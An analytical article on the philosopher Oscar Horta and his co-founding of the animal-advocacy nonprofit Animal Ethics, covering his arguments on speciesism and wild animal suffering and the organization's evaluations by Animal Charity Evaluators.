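# Oscar Horta and the organization Animal Ethics

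## How Horta came to co-found Animal Ethics, 1993 to 2014

Animal Ethics is a small nonprofit based in Oakland, California. Oscar Horta, a Spanish moral philosopher and animal activist, founded it in 2012 with Leah McKelvie and Daniel Dorado. It publishes explanations of ethical questions about animals in many languages, and its staff and volunteers give talks, hand out leaflets and do research. It is separate from the Oxford Centre for Animal Ethics and the UPF-Centre for Animal Ethics in Barcelona, which also appear in Horta's biography.

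The organization's main subject is speciesism, which means giving individuals worse treatment or consideration, without justification, because of their species. In *Seeking to Increase Awareness of Speciesism and Its Impact on All Animals*, McKelvie (2015) gives the example that people who accept what happens to pigs often assume that doing the same to dogs would be wrong. Antispeciesism is both the view that speciesism is wrong and the advocacy based on that view. Antispeciesists like Horta and McKelvie hold that sentience is what counts. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that are good or bad for oneself, such as enjoyment and suffering.

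Wild animal suffering means harm to animals living in the wild, including harm from natural causes such as hunger, disease, parasites and predation. Animal Ethics wants people to take this harm seriously and help the animals where they can. The idea has attracted money and supporters from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.

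### From Galicia to a thesis on speciesism

Horta was born in 1974 and grew up by the sea in Galicia, in northwest Spain. He described his early years in Q and Jojo's *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)* (2025), an episode of a Chinese vegan podcast. As a small child he caught shrimp and crabs. One day he saw people boil them alive and heard them trying to get free, and he resolved never to catch or eat them again. Later he refused to eat rabbit when his parents announced it for dinner. But he didn't extend either refusal to other animals, and said he "never made the connection".

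That came in his teens, when he was involved in social causes and some of his friends had stopped eating animals. Horta liked meat and resisted, then found he had no arguments on his side. He still doubted his willpower, so he cut down in steps, first leaving animals out of the meals he cooked himself, then out of those he ordered when he went out. After a couple of months he noticed that he was not eating animals at all, and decided to see how long he could keep it up. He dates this to "maybe 1993" and his turn to veganism to a year later. He recalled these dates three decades later, but they fit fairly well with an interview from about 2010, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Oscar Horta*, in which he said he had been vegan for "a bit more than 15 years".

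In an earlier interview, Koeder's *Morals is about the ultimate reasons why you do things* (2018), Horta said he went vegan because of what he saw as strong arguments, not because he felt empathy for animals. This seems slightly at odds with his horror as a boy listening to the crabs, but both accounts could be true if he was reacting only to those animals and it took an argument to extend his concern to others. Being persuaded this way probably helps explain why the organization he later helped start puts so much effort into explanations and arguments.

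Horta learned of speciesism only after he had become vegan, and he says the concept is what really changed his mind. He came to believe that speciesism harms more individuals than any injustice against humans does, and he decided that defending animals was the most important thing he could do with his life. He gave no year for this decision, but according to Animal Charity Evaluators' short biography, *Oscar Horta*, he has been active in the antispeciesist and vegan movement since the mid-1990s, so it probably came within a year or two of his going vegan.

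Horta guesses that Spain had 20 or 30 vegans at the time, maybe a few more. He knew five or six of them, none in Galicia, and saw them once or twice a year. He went on to serve as an organizer and spokesperson for two Spanish groups, Alternativa para la Liberación Animal (Alternative for Animal Liberation) and Derechos para los Animales (Rights for Animals), which later merged to form Equanimal. In November 2012, Equanimal joined forces with Igualdad Animal (Animal Equality). Horta, McKelvie and Dorado started Animal Ethics that same year, but none of the founders' accounts discussed below connects the two events, and the timing may be a coincidence.

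Alongside his activism, Horta worked on the same subject as an academic. He finished a philosophy degree at the University of Santiago de Compostela in 1999 and a doctorate there in 2007, with a thesis whose title translates as "A Challenge to Bioethics: The Issue of Speciesism". The same year he won a prize from the Oxford Centre for Animal Ethics for an essay on the Catalan philosopher José Ferrater Mora. He lectured at Santiago from 2005 to 2009, visited Rutgers University in the United States for a year, held a Spanish research fellowship until 2011, and then returned to Santiago as a lecturer. In 2010 he published papers on what speciesism is and on the suffering of animals in nature. He therefore had a university post when Animal Ethics began, but did not become a professor until 2018.

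Few people were working on the second of these topics when Horta started making the case about wild animals around 2008. He could count the people he knew who cared about it on one hand, he told Dylan Matthews for Vox's *Wild animal suffering is the new frontier of animal welfare* (2021). Some academics had already written about it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had tried to estimate the extent of suffering in nature in 1995, another economist, Tyler Cowen, had published a paper on the subject in 2003, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had defended protecting prey from predators in 2006. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who wrote a widely noticed New York Times essay on predation in 2010, credited Horta with getting him interested in the question.

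### The reasons for founding it

McKelvie gave the earliest of three accounts, in her June 2015 report for the journal *Relations*. She wrote that the founders had realized that ordinary people had trouble finding simple explanations of ethical questions about animals, and that academics in the field had trouble finding studies they could use. The founders also saw a need for an organization that would address speciesism "in all its forms". Other groups drew attention to particular ways people harm animals, but in her view they seldom stressed the root cause and sometimes overlooked it. Much of the report is about animals in the wild, but McKelvie did not list them among the reasons for starting the organization.

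Two months later, on 19 August 2015, McKelvie and Horta spoke with the research director of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a US nonprofit with roots in effective altruism that reviews animal charities and recommends some to donors. The summary, Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Leah McKelvie and Oscar Horta, Animal Ethics* (2015), names three gaps in animal advocacy that the organization meant to fill:

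- The movement had promoted vegan living and campaigned for better conditions on farms, but had paid much less attention to speciesism as the problem underneath.
- The arguments in defense of animals were little known outside philosophy. Animal Ethics wanted to bring them to academics in other fields, to activists and to the general public.
- Few organizations worked on the suffering of animals in the wild, and so basic research on its extent and on possible solutions was missing.

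The source is a summary, not a transcript, and it presents the gaps as the organization's view, so we cannot tell which ones came from Horta and which from McKelvie. Horta and McKelvie were also answering a question about goals, three years after the founding, so treating the gaps as reasons for founding the organization is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Horta gave his own account on 14 March 2026, in a Portuguese-language interview with two Brazilian researchers whose doctoral stays at Santiago he had co-supervised (Horta, Morgado and Ludolf, *Oscar Horta*, 2026). He said Animal Ethics was created to work in areas that were very important for animals but that animal advocates were not attending to. It has therefore focused on questioning speciesism, promoting help for wild animals, and getting people to consider the most neglected animals, such as invertebrates, and animals who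 will live in the future.

All three accounts give the neglect of speciesism as a reason for founding Animal Ethics. McKelvie treated help for wild animals as part of the work, but by August 2015 it was one of the three gaps, and it remains one in the 2026 account. Only the 2026 account gives invertebrates and future animals as reasons.

Hints of the newer points appeared in 2015. McKelvie wrote of "all sentient beings" and of animals who lay thousands or even millions of eggs, a description that fits many invertebrates. She also wrote about the future, but mainly as a time when technology might make it possible to help wild animals on a large scale if the public supported it, which is different from counting the animals who will be alive then. By November 2018 Horta was making the newer points explicitly. When Koeder asked which topics deserved more attention, he named future animals, wild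 animals and invertebrates, and added that activists should care more about changing attitudes and not only behavior.

Most likely, these concerns became more prominent after the founding, and Horta, looking back, grouped them with the original ones. His wording allows for this, since "its focus has been" describes what the organization has done at least as much as why it exists. He dated one newer subject, artificial intelligence, to recent years. In 2026 he described the website and its many languages as work the organization had done, but did not mention one of the reasons given in 2015, which was how hard it was for people to find a basic explanation. The 2015 accounts deserve more weight as evidence of what motivated the founders in 2012, because they are a decade closer to the event and McKelvie was explicitly reporting what the founders had realized.

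Another possible reason for founding Animal Ethics was to promote welfare biology, a proposed scientific field that studies how well animals fare in the wild and how they could be helped. Ng coined the term. The Wikipedia article *Animal Ethics (organization)* reports that Horta "has said" that promoting this field was one reason for establishing the organization, and it cites the Vox article. But Matthews, the Vox reporter, wrote in his own words that Horta founded Animal Ethics to promote the idea of welfare biology, and did not quote Horta on the point. He may well have been paraphrasing Horta. The aim is also closely related to the lack of wild-animal research that McKelvie and Horta described to ACE, though neither 2015 account uses the term. Promoting welfare biology seems a fair broad description of one of the organization's aims, but there is no good source for Horta himself giving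 it as a reason for founding the organization.

### 2012, 2013 or 2014

Animal Ethics told Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) in a private document that it was founded in 2012, incorporated in 2013, and legally recognized in 2014 as a 501(c)(3) organization, the American category for tax-exempt charities. These dates appear in a note to ACE's *Animal Ethics* (2017), the second of its two reviews. McKelvie's report and the summary of the conversation with her and Horta also give 2012 as the founding year.

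Horta, however, told his Brazilian interviewers that Animal Ethics began in 2013. He did not explain the date, but it matches the incorporation. The organization may also have first become publicly visible that year, since its web page on helping animals in the wild is dated August 2013. The best summary is that three people started the project in 2012 and it became a legal entity the next year. An online charity directory, *Animal Ethics Inc*, gives the date of establishment as May 2019. That cannot be right, because ACE had already reviewed the organization twice by then. The date more likely reflects a later change in the tax register.

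### Three directors

Horta, McKelvie and Dorado shared the role of director from the beginning. They worked mainly as volunteers, and in August 2015 the organization had one full-time employee, who did administrative work and helped with writing and outreach. *Animal Ethics* (2015), Animal Charity Evaluators' first review of the organization, explains that they managed on so little because the early work of building up a body of research and a framework for the organization took more of the founders' time than money. By the summer of 2015 they had published only about half of what they had researched and written, because they had found that publishing all of it took too long.

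In its 2017 review, Animal Charity Evaluators described Horta as a moral philosopher, Dorado as a lawyer specializing in animal law, and McKelvie as an operations specialist who had worked at think tanks and technology startups. The charity directory lists the organization in care of McKelvie in Oakland, which may be why it is an American charity even though Horta, one of its founders, is Spanish.

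The three also made up the whole board, which gave ACE some concern. In 2017, five years in, Animal Ethics told ACE that board members made the final decisions together. It said they consulted staff and volunteers about their own fields and would not plan anything in an area against the wishes of its coordinator. There is no comparable account of the first two years, but the directorship was shared from the start, which suggests much the same way of working. The tax filings for 2020 to 2024 listed in Grantable's *Animal Ethics Inc* name Horta as president and Dorado as vice president, but these later titles are weak evidence of who made decisions in 2012.

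Horta was the philosopher of the three, but McKelvie and Dorado also worked on the ideas behind the organization. McKelvie wrote the 2015 report that sets out the case against speciesism and for helping wild animals, and Dorado published an annotated bibliography on interventions in the wild the same year. Journalists and interviewers tend to call Horta "the founder", and the Vox article does so a few paragraphs after correctly introducing him as a co-founder.

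Most of what can be credited to Horta alone came before Animal Ethics: his thesis, his 2010 papers, and the years he spent making the case about wild animals when hardly anyone he knew cared about it. He brought a worked-out position on speciesism and suffering in nature, and the organization's program is close to it. All three founders share the credit for diagnosing what the movement lacked, deciding to found Animal Ethics, and working unpaid in its first years. Nothing they have published shows who first proposed the idea.

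## The ideas the organization was built to spread

Most of what Animal Ethics teaches was already in two papers that Horta published in 2010, two years before the organization was founded. In one he argued that whether an individual's interests count should not depend on its species, and in the other that animals in nature suffer far more than most people imagine.

### Who counts, and why

In *What Is Speciesism?*, Horta (2010) defined speciesism as "unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment" of those not classified as members of some favored species. Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined the word in 1970, wanted to reserve its strict sense for discrimination that appeals to species itself. Horta disagreed, drawing an analogy with racism. If a man treats black people worse because he thinks their culture is less developed, we call him a racist even though his stated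 reason is culture. Horta likewise considers it speciesist to disregard animals on the grounds that they lack intelligence.

Horta's definition of speciesism includes the word "unjustified", so he has to show that favoring humans is unjustified before he can call it speciesist. Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, notes that other philosophers would prefer to define the word in purely descriptive terms and argue separately about whether speciesism is wrong. The choice of definition makes little difference, because Horta has to make that argument either way.

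Horta sorts the defenses of human priority by what they appeal to. Some people hold that humans matter more simply because they are human. Others appeal to something nobody can check, such as a higher metaphysical status or being God's chosen species. Horta replies that both groups assume the superiority they are supposed to establish. The remaining defenses appeal to things we can check, such as intelligence, language, sympathy among humans, or human power over animals.

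He answers these with the argument from species overlap, which is that no such feature belongs to all humans and only to humans. Babies and some people with brain injuries lack complex intellectual abilities. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* includes the examples of orphans and elderly people with no one who loves them, and of enslaved people, who have no power. If lacking these things justified giving animals less consideration, it would justify giving these humans less too. The argument is more commonly called "the argument from marginal cases", a name Horta dislikes because the people in question are as human as anyone else.

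This argument exposes an inconsistency, but someone could escape it by accepting that both animals and some humans count for less. To say what does matter, Horta needs the argument from relevance. Animal Ethics' *The argument from relevance* sets it out in six steps, which go roughly like this:

1. We should make decisions on the basis of what is relevant to their effects.
2. Respecting someone means considering how our decisions could harm or benefit them, and trying to benefit and not harm them.
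3. What is relevant to being harmed or benefited is the capacity to be harmed or benefited.
4. So we should respect those who can be harmed or benefited.
5. Those are the sentient beings.
6. So we should respect sentient beings.

Intelligence and relationships still affect how someone can be harmed. A person who understands a threat can feel fear where another would not, and only someone with friends can lose them. But neither determines whether someone can be harmed at all. The website compares using them as a test to giving driver's licenses to the unemployed and unemployment benefits to people who can drive. In his book *Making a Stand for Animals*, which Rozas (2023) reviewed in *Otro paso adelante en defensa de los animales*, Horta similarly says it would be absurd to require sick people to have a medical degree before they can be treated.

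The argument relies mostly on its first step. Horta admitted in a footnote to the 2010 paper that the argument depends on the hypothesis that what is morally relevant should match what is relevant to being harmed or benefited. He thought many of us would feel compelled to accept it, but people who think morality is partly about loyalty or reciprocity may not.

The argument also does not establish the equal consideration for all sentient beings that Animal Ethics wants. According to Hopster, the American philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that how bad a pain is depends on the creature that feels it. Kagan could therefore agree that every sentient being counts and still deny that they count equally. In a later article for Oxford Public Philosophy, Horta described another argument that bears more directly on equality. He thinks that if each of us had to live through every animal's life in turn,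 including every human's, probably no one would honestly choose a world in which humans come first.

McKelvie used the argument from relevance in her 2015 report, writing that speciesism is unjustified because it disregards relevant factors, such as whether our actions or inactions can harm the individuals in question. She added that impartial consideration does not mean treating all animals the same as humans, and that every major ethical theory, followed consistently, requires us to give animals much more consideration than we do. Horta still used both arguments in his 2026 interview with Morgado and Ludolf. He said that some humans lack complex cognitive abilities, or anyone's sympathy, or power, and that what matters is whether we can affect someone for better or worse.

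### Bernard Williams and the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality toward our own species in an essay called "The Human Prejudice". In Hopster's summary, Williams argued that ethics is unavoidably a human project that relies on human concepts. He also argued that we cannot help seeing "being human" as morally relevant, and that a prejudice in favor of humans is defensible even if it is a prejudice. The argument from species overlap doesn't work against this view, because the view doesn't depend on humans having some special ability, and a newborn baby is as human as an adult.

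Horta lists Williams among those who put human interests first by definition, without giving any argument. He replies that such views beg the question, because they give no reason to anyone who doubts that being human matters in itself. This seems too quick, since Williams did offer a reason, his account of what ethics is. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who made the idea of speciesism famous, had a better reply, that people could defend racism and sexism the same way. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams's conclusions against both Singer and Julian Savulescu, who complained that Williams underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism.

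Horta could also answer Williams with the argument from relevance. Even if only humans do ethics, it doesn't follow that ethics should mainly be about humans. But this answer again depends on the hypothesis in his footnote, which Williams's defenders have no obvious reason to grant.

### Two survivors out of a thousand

If what matters is whether someone can be harmed, it shouldn't matter whether the harm comes from a farmer or a parasite. Many people assume that animals in the wild mostly live well. In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, Horta (2010) argues that this is because they picture large adult animals, such as tigers, whales and elephants, whereas most animals are small and die before they grow up.

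If a pair of animals has 1,000 young in a lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average only about two of the young survive to breed and replace their parents. Many species have far more young. Horta cites 6,000 to 20,000 eggs for a bullfrog and around 8,500 for an American lobster.

Horta introduces the point with the Verhulst equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of animals, r is their rate of reproduction and K is the largest population the environment can support. As N approaches K, growth falls to zero, so deaths must cancel out births. Biologists use "r-selection" for the strategy of having many offspring and investing little in each, and "K-selection" for having few and investing a lot. Horta acknowledges that the division is a simplification, but says that r-selection is the general rule among invertebrates, by far the most numerous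 animals, and widespread among fish and amphibians. He also writes as though K determined the survival rate of the young, when it only limits the size of the population. This doesn't undermine his argument, which needs only a fairly stable population and many offspring.

So far we know only that most animals die young. To conclude that suffering predominates in nature, we would also need to know:

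- whether the young are sentient by the time they die
- how painful their deaths are
- how much good the survivors enjoy

Horta argues that many animals die before they can feel anything, but many others live long enough to be sentient. Those animals usually starve or get eaten, so their deaths are probably painful, and they have had almost no time to enjoy anything. He grants that some small animals may not be sentient and that a very short life can contain only so much suffering. Both points lower his estimate of the total suffering, but he thinks so many animals die that suffering still far outweighs enjoyment.

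His example is the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes a million adults and 2 million eggs at each spawning. He gives each egg a 10% chance of becoming a young fish, gives young fish a 10% chance of being sentient, and supposes that each suffers for just ten seconds before dying. This comes to 200 billion seconds of suffering, or about 6,300 years, every time the cod reproduce. (He counted all million cod as laying eggs. Only the females do, so the figure should be about half that.)

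Three thousand years of suffering has to be compared with the time the adults spend alive. A million adult cod live a million years between them every year, so if they spawn once a year, Horta's assumptions imply about 300 times as much adult life as dying. For suffering to predominate among these fish, either the adults' lives must be bad as well, or a second of dying must outweigh about five minutes of ordinary cod life. The second isn't absurd if the death is agonizing and ordinary cod life is only mildly pleasant. Horta also meant his numbers to be low, and when he republished the paper he revised them because they seemed too moderate. If all the young fish are sentient and take five minutes to die, there is about as much dying as adult life. The answer depends heavily on guesses about the minds of very young fish, and on how much the adults enjoy their lives, which Horta never estimates.

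Later work has cast doubt on the conclusion. In 1995, Yew-Kwang Ng concluded from a mathematical model of evolution that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng corrected an error in that model and found that it no longer favored either answer. Heather Browning and Walter Veit challenged the main lines of evidence for the pessimistic view, including the evidence from early deaths, in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023). They argued that wild animals may often have much better lives than people in this field assume, and that both sides are relying on intuition until there are better ways to measure welfare in the wild.

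Groff and Ng's correction removes an independent reason to believe Horta's conclusion, but it doesn't directly refute him, because he mainly took from Ng the importance of how animals reproduce. Browning and Veit's criticism is a greater threat to his argument because it concerns the quantities that the cod example leaves to guesswork. Animal Ethics is fairly careful in *Why wild animal suffering matters*, where it writes that population dynamics "suggest" that suffering prevails over happiness. Horta's 2010 claim that we have "very strong reasons" to believe this now looks overconfident.

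### Helping animals in the wild

Horta's practical conclusion does not depend on that claim. He points out in the same paper that we would have reasons to reduce the harms wild animals suffer even if most of them had good lives. He thinks the balance of happiness and suffering still matters, because people who believe nature is a happy place may be too cautious about changing it, and some utilitarians would have a reason to preserve it even at the expense of the animals who suffer there.

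Some help for wild animals is already possible. Horta mentioned feeding them in severe winters and curing diseases, and McKelvie added rescuing orphaned and injured animals. Horta's strongest example is vaccination. In his 2026 interview, he said that programs against rabies and other diseases had saved millions of wild animals from terribly painful deaths. Governments have usually run these programs to protect people, but they show that large-scale help is feasible.

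Horta acknowledged in 2010 that help of this kind would reach only a small number of animals and would not address the main problem, the huge number of early deaths. He therefore recommended putting most effort into open debate about nature, activism against speciesism, and research into what people could do later.

Horta concluded that it is speciesist to object to intervention because it might do more harm than good. He argued that humans already alter nature all the time for farming, building and conservation, and few people object. If humans were the ones dying, he wrote, nobody would call it too dangerous to alter an ecosystem to save them.

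This is a fair reply to people who worry about side effects only when animals are the beneficiaries, but it doesn't do much to answer those who worry about the animals themselves. Horta's own population argument gives some support to that worry. If food limits the size of a population, vaccinating the young may just mean that more of them starve. Horta and his colleagues seem to accept the concern in practice. McKelvie wrote of helping without affecting habitats in ways that do more harm than good, and in 2026 Horta recommended helping where it causes no indirect harm, or else researching how to help effectively.

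There is also a principled case for leaving wild animals alone. As Hopster describes their theory, the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka see wild animals as sovereign over their own territory and accept intervention only if it respects that sovereignty. Hopster calls the theory "thoroughly non-speciesist" because it is based on how animals relate to human society, not on their species. If that is right, Horta was wrong to say that only a speciesist could reject his conclusion. He could still ask whether we would respect the sovereignty of a human society in which almost every child died.

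### Changing attitudes first

If large-scale help has to wait for better knowledge, the most useful thing to do now may be to make sure people will want to help. McKelvie argued this in 2015, warning that attitudes toward helping wild animals were not keeping pace with technology.

The strategy is a form of moral circle expansion, the attempt to widen the set of beings whose interests people and institutions take into account. In a 2017 statement of its mission, Animal Ethics said that it aimed to shift attitudes toward speciesism, the exploitation of animals, and the habit of dismissing help for wild animals. It did not aim to stop particular ways of harming animals, because other organizations were already working on those. It extended moral consideration to all future sentient beings, "whatever their nature may be", and said it tried to avoid work that benefited beings alive now at the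 expense of those who come later.

According to Rozas, Horta argues in the book that most of the animals we can affect do not exist yet. Spreading information against speciesism could therefore be the best thing we can do for animals, if it means fewer people are speciesist in the future. A campaign against one kind of cage helps the animals who would otherwise live in it, while a change in attitudes could also help fish, insects, wild animals, and animals in kinds of farming that nobody has invented yet.

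Horta also doesn't think that persuading people to go vegan is enough. He gives the example of a vegan who avoids harming animals but donates only to help humans, believing that we should always help our own species first. That person is still a speciesist, and would presumably take little interest in wild animals.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on attitudes lasting and changing what people do. Campaigners against cages can count the farms that stop using them, while Animal Ethics has to hope that someone persuaded in 2015 will still care, and act on it, when it matters. In its reviews, Animal Charity Evaluators considered whether this kind of outreach changes behavior.

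This approach also meant the organization had to decide how much of its message to present to newcomers. In the August 2015 conversation with Animal Charity Evaluators, McKelvie and Horta said they had posted some controversial things on social media from the beginning and tried to be clear about speciesism. But they avoided discussing too many of the most controversial subjects while building an audience that knew little about them. Later they began to post more provocative material, including papers on predation and intervention in the wild. The proportion of controversial posts stayed the same, and they called the change "not a huge shift".

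They were also wary of judging posts by popularity alone. They said a general post about helping animals in nature might get plenty of praise, while one that explained the scale of wild animal suffering and the need for humans to act might get less discussion and more criticism. So they also considered whether a post explained the ethical issue clearly. Alongside the harder material, they kept posting appealing pictures and videos of people helping wild animals, to encourage the view that such help is good.

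## Effective altruism and the two evaluations by Animal Charity Evaluators

Effective altruists look for large problems that few people are working on, then for the most cost-effective ways to help. Animal Ethics chose its subject for much the same reasons. In a 2017 statement of its values, which Animal Charity Evaluators quoted, it accepted that some methods work better than others and said it was prepared to change its own "on the basis of the strongest evidence available".

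Animal Ethics also taught effective altruists about wild animal suffering, according to its report *A summary of our work in 2019* (2019). It has posted on the effective altruism movement's online forum since that year, and in 2020 Horta took part in a talk on wild animal welfare research for EA Global, the movement's conference series.

Brian Tomasik, who writes essays on how to reduce suffering, was an early supporter of Animal Ethics. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the organization, it was one of two animal welfare organizations he recommended. The entry cites his February 2015 essay about the Humane Slaughter Association, presumably the other one. ACE used Tomasik's estimates when it wrote that wild vertebrates outnumber farmed ones by a thousand to one, and that with insects the ratio is a billion to one. So his recommendation and ACE's view of how much good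 Animal Ethics might do are not fully independent.

The wiki entry also reports that Animal Ethics had received $70,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022. EA Funds' *June 2018* (2018) explains that this was a single grant. The fund manager wrote that possible ways to help wild animals were still limited "and may be unwise", so it made sense to build an academic field to study the problem. Three groups had settled on this strategy, each with its own approach. The manager was unsure which approach was best and funded all three, giving $70,000 to Animal Ethics, $40,000 to Utility Farm and $30,000 to Wild-Animal Suffering Research.

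The amounts depended on how much more money each group could use, so Animal Ethics' larger grant doesn't mean the manager thought it was the best of the three. But the grant was more than Animal Ethics had expected to spend in all of 2017. A year later, the same fund gave $65,000 to another group, Wild Animal Initiative, and nothing to Animal Ethics, according to the list of grants in EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019). The list doesn't show whether Animal Ethics applied.

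### 0.7 animals per dollar

On 1 December 2015, Animal Charity Evaluators named Animal Ethics a "standout charity", the lower of its two levels of recommendation. It considered the organization's work in academia especially promising, because academics are used to broad arguments and slow results. It withheld the higher level, "top charity", because neither the organization nor its methods had a long track record.

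ACE also estimated how many animals Animal Ethics spared per dollar spent. ACE assumed that a talk or leaflet about speciesism had the same effect as other animal advocacy, and used calculators it had built for online ads and leaflets.

| Program | Share of 2015 budget | Expected reach | Cost per unit | Animals spared per dollar | Share × animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talks | 3% | 800 attendees | $2.02 | 6.8 | 0.20 |
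| Social media | 16% | 36,500 shares | $0.24 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Leaflets and stalls | 47% | 20,000 leaflets | $1.30 | 1.1 | 0.52 |

The last column adds up to 0.73, and ACE published a total of 0.7, so this is almost certainly how it combined the figures. The three programs account for only 66% of the budget. ACE left out the website and the research because it had no usable measure of their results, so in practice they count as zero. Dividing by only the money spent on the three programs would have given 1.1.

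Much of this is guesswork. ACE assumed that hearing a talk had five times the effect of seeing an online ad, so talks produce more than a quarter of the total with 3% of the budget. It assumed that a Facebook share had only 2.5% of the effect of an ad, mainly because many followers had probably already cut down on animal products. Working back from its figure for talks seems to give about 0.3 animals per dollar rather than 0.06, though the total would still be only about 0.8.

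ACE noted that 0.7 was at the low end for charities it had reviewed in this depth, but gave the figure little weight. Even the strongest parts of the calculation were extremely uncertain, and Animal Ethics was a young organization that was still mostly producing material. The estimate also left out possible effects such as spreading antispeciesist ideas in academia.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats Animal Ethics as a group that persuades people to eat fewer animals, which is only part of what it hopes to do. A talk about parasites in wild animals, for example, might have very little effect on what people eat. The figure also depends heavily on printing costs. By 2017, Animal Ethics was handing out hundreds of thousands of leaflets a year and spending less on them than before. Its leafleting would have become at least ten times as cost-effective under the 2015 method, even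 though no one had learned whether the leaflets changed anyone's mind.

### Losing the recommendation

In November 2017, Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) published a second review of Animal Ethics and ended its standout status. This time ACE gave no cost-effectiveness figure. It had made a rough calculation, but this required guessing how likely Animal Ethics was to make other advocates take wild animal suffering more seriously, and how good that would be. ACE had not estimated the long-term effects of any other charity, so it thought a comparison would be unfair.

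Money doesn't seem to have been the problem. Animal Ethics took in $87,515 in 2016 and spent $46,973. For 2017 it expected $45,000 to $60,000 in income and $62,000 in expenses. ACE thought the organization could use another $200,000 to $400,000 over the following year, mainly to hire staff, but expected most of that gap to stay unfilled because Animal Ethics had never made fundraising a priority. ACE also inferred from the accounts that income limited spending, which is an odd reading of 2016, when Animal Ethics left nearly half its revenue unspent.

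Too little visible progress since 2015 counted against Animal Ethics. The organization had added 92 articles to its website since the beginning of 2016, for a total of 127, and had given 40 talks in the first eight months of 2017, but ACE wanted signs that this work was bringing it closer to its long-term goals.

Animal Ethics answered that it worked on ideas and attitudes, and so judged itself by its progress on tasks that furthered its mission. It thought it was too early to look for a change in the general public, but said it had already seen one among animal advocates, effective altruists and academics. It planned to survey advocates and count citations of its research later. ACE considered these plans reasonable. However, completing a task on schedule is little evidence that the task was worth doing, and the change Animal Ethics reported was its own impression.

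In the organization's defense, two years was too short for many of the results it was aiming for to appear, though it was reasonable to say that Animal Ethics had not yet shown results. ACE had praised academic work in 2015 partly because academics are used to long timescales, and it accepted in both reviews that citation counts mean little for the first few years.

ACE's second complaint was that it knew of no case in which Animal Ethics had significantly changed a program because of evidence about how well it worked. In their August 2015 conversation with ACE, McKelvie and Horta had said they would change their approach if the data showed that something was failing. They had already scaled back their publishing plans and put more time into social media, but they did this because of workload, not because of evidence that a program wasn't persuading people. ACE acknowledged that the organization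 might have been too young and small to have had reason to make such a change.

A group is also unlikely to discover that a program is failing if it doesn't measure the program's effects. Leaflets and stalls were the largest item in the 2015 estimate. ACE said then that it would like to see research on them, but two years later there was none. Animal Ethics argued that its leaflets were too different from leaflets about diet for the existing research to apply. ACE agreed, but thought this was a reason for Animal Ethics to do its own research, for example by surveying people's attitudes before and after they received a leaflet.

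Animal Ethics also said it didn't have the resources for a large study of whether something else would be more cost-effective. That is believable on a budget of about $60,000, but a modest survey of people who had taken a leaflet would have required far fewer resources. This is probably the best-founded criticism in either review.

ACE's criticism of the board was milder. Horta and McKelvie both held leadership posts, while Dorado, the third member, did not. American guidelines recommend at least five members and little overlap with the staff. ACE thought the evidence for these guidelines was weak and the arrangement reasonable for such a small group, but said it would be much more concerned if Animal Ethics grew as planned without changing its board. Animal Ethics replied that the board consulted staff and volunteers when making decisions, but this doesn't provide an outside check.

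### Concern before solutions

Because nobody knew which interventions would help wild animals most, ACE also asked whether research on that should come before promoting the cause, or at least alongside it. Animal Ethics replied in writing in the organization's name, so we can't credit the answer to Horta in particular.

Animal Ethics argued that most people have never considered that what happens to wild animals might be a serious problem, so the main obstacle is a lack of concern rather than ignorance about how to help. Raising concern would bring in new people, some of them researchers, who could then work out what to do. Animal Ethics also thought that academics could do far more of this research than animal charities, and that politicians and educators would take the academics' work more seriously. It therefore wanted its own research mainly to raise interest in the subject, and left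 the choice of the best interventions to others.

The argument is a good one for an organization of this size. With $60,000 a year, it could not have run a serious research program on animals in the wild, but it might have persuaded a few academics to start one. The fund manager at EA Funds gave a similar reason for the 2018 grant. However, the argument supports work in universities much better than it supports handing out leaflets in the street, since few people who take a leaflet will be in a position to do the research. There is also a risk that people who become concerned before anyone knows what helps will support something harmful.

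ACE also worried that many people have strong intuitions against intervening in nature. Some critics thought that the problem of factory farming would largely have to be solved first. But Animal Ethics said that, in its experience, people were receptive, and more willing to accept the idea of helping wild animals than veganism, because helping wild animals seemed less demanding. It added that other animal organizations feared a bad reaction but had no evidence for this.

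The idea is undemanding, but this could also be a weakness, because someone can agree that we should help wild animals and then do nothing about it. ACE had similarly warned in 2015 that material about wild animals often has no direct connection to anything the reader does, "so that attitudes may change without causing corresponding changes in behavior".

### Attitudes and behavior in experiments

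The closest evidence on this comes from experiments with messages against speciesism, though none of those described here used Animal Ethics' own materials. Faunalytics, a research organization that serves animal advocates, summarized two of these experiments in *What Are Effective Interventions To Shift Speciesist Attitudes And Behaviors?* The researchers showed people a video of drawings in which humans and animals swap roles, such as a crocodile carrying a purse made of human skin. The first study had 231 students and the second had 399 people recruited online, and each included a control group that saw no video.

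The video did not make people less speciesist in either study. Viewers intended more strongly to cut down on things that harm animals, such as eating meat, but they were no more likely to sign an animal rights petition. Among the students, 79% signed after the video and 77% without it. In the second study, about 55% of both groups signed. Intentions changed while attitudes did not, which is almost the reverse of what ACE feared. But Faunalytics points out that signing a petition is a poor test of how someone lives.

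A follow-up, *Towards sustainability by reducing speciesism* (2025), came closer to measuring behavior. In its first experiment, with 603 people, some participants watched a video of real practices in farming and other industries. Others also imagined themselves in the animals' position, and a third group then took a fake test and were told they were biased toward harming animals. None of this significantly changed speciesist attitudes, but the second and third groups more strongly intended to change their behavior than the controls did.

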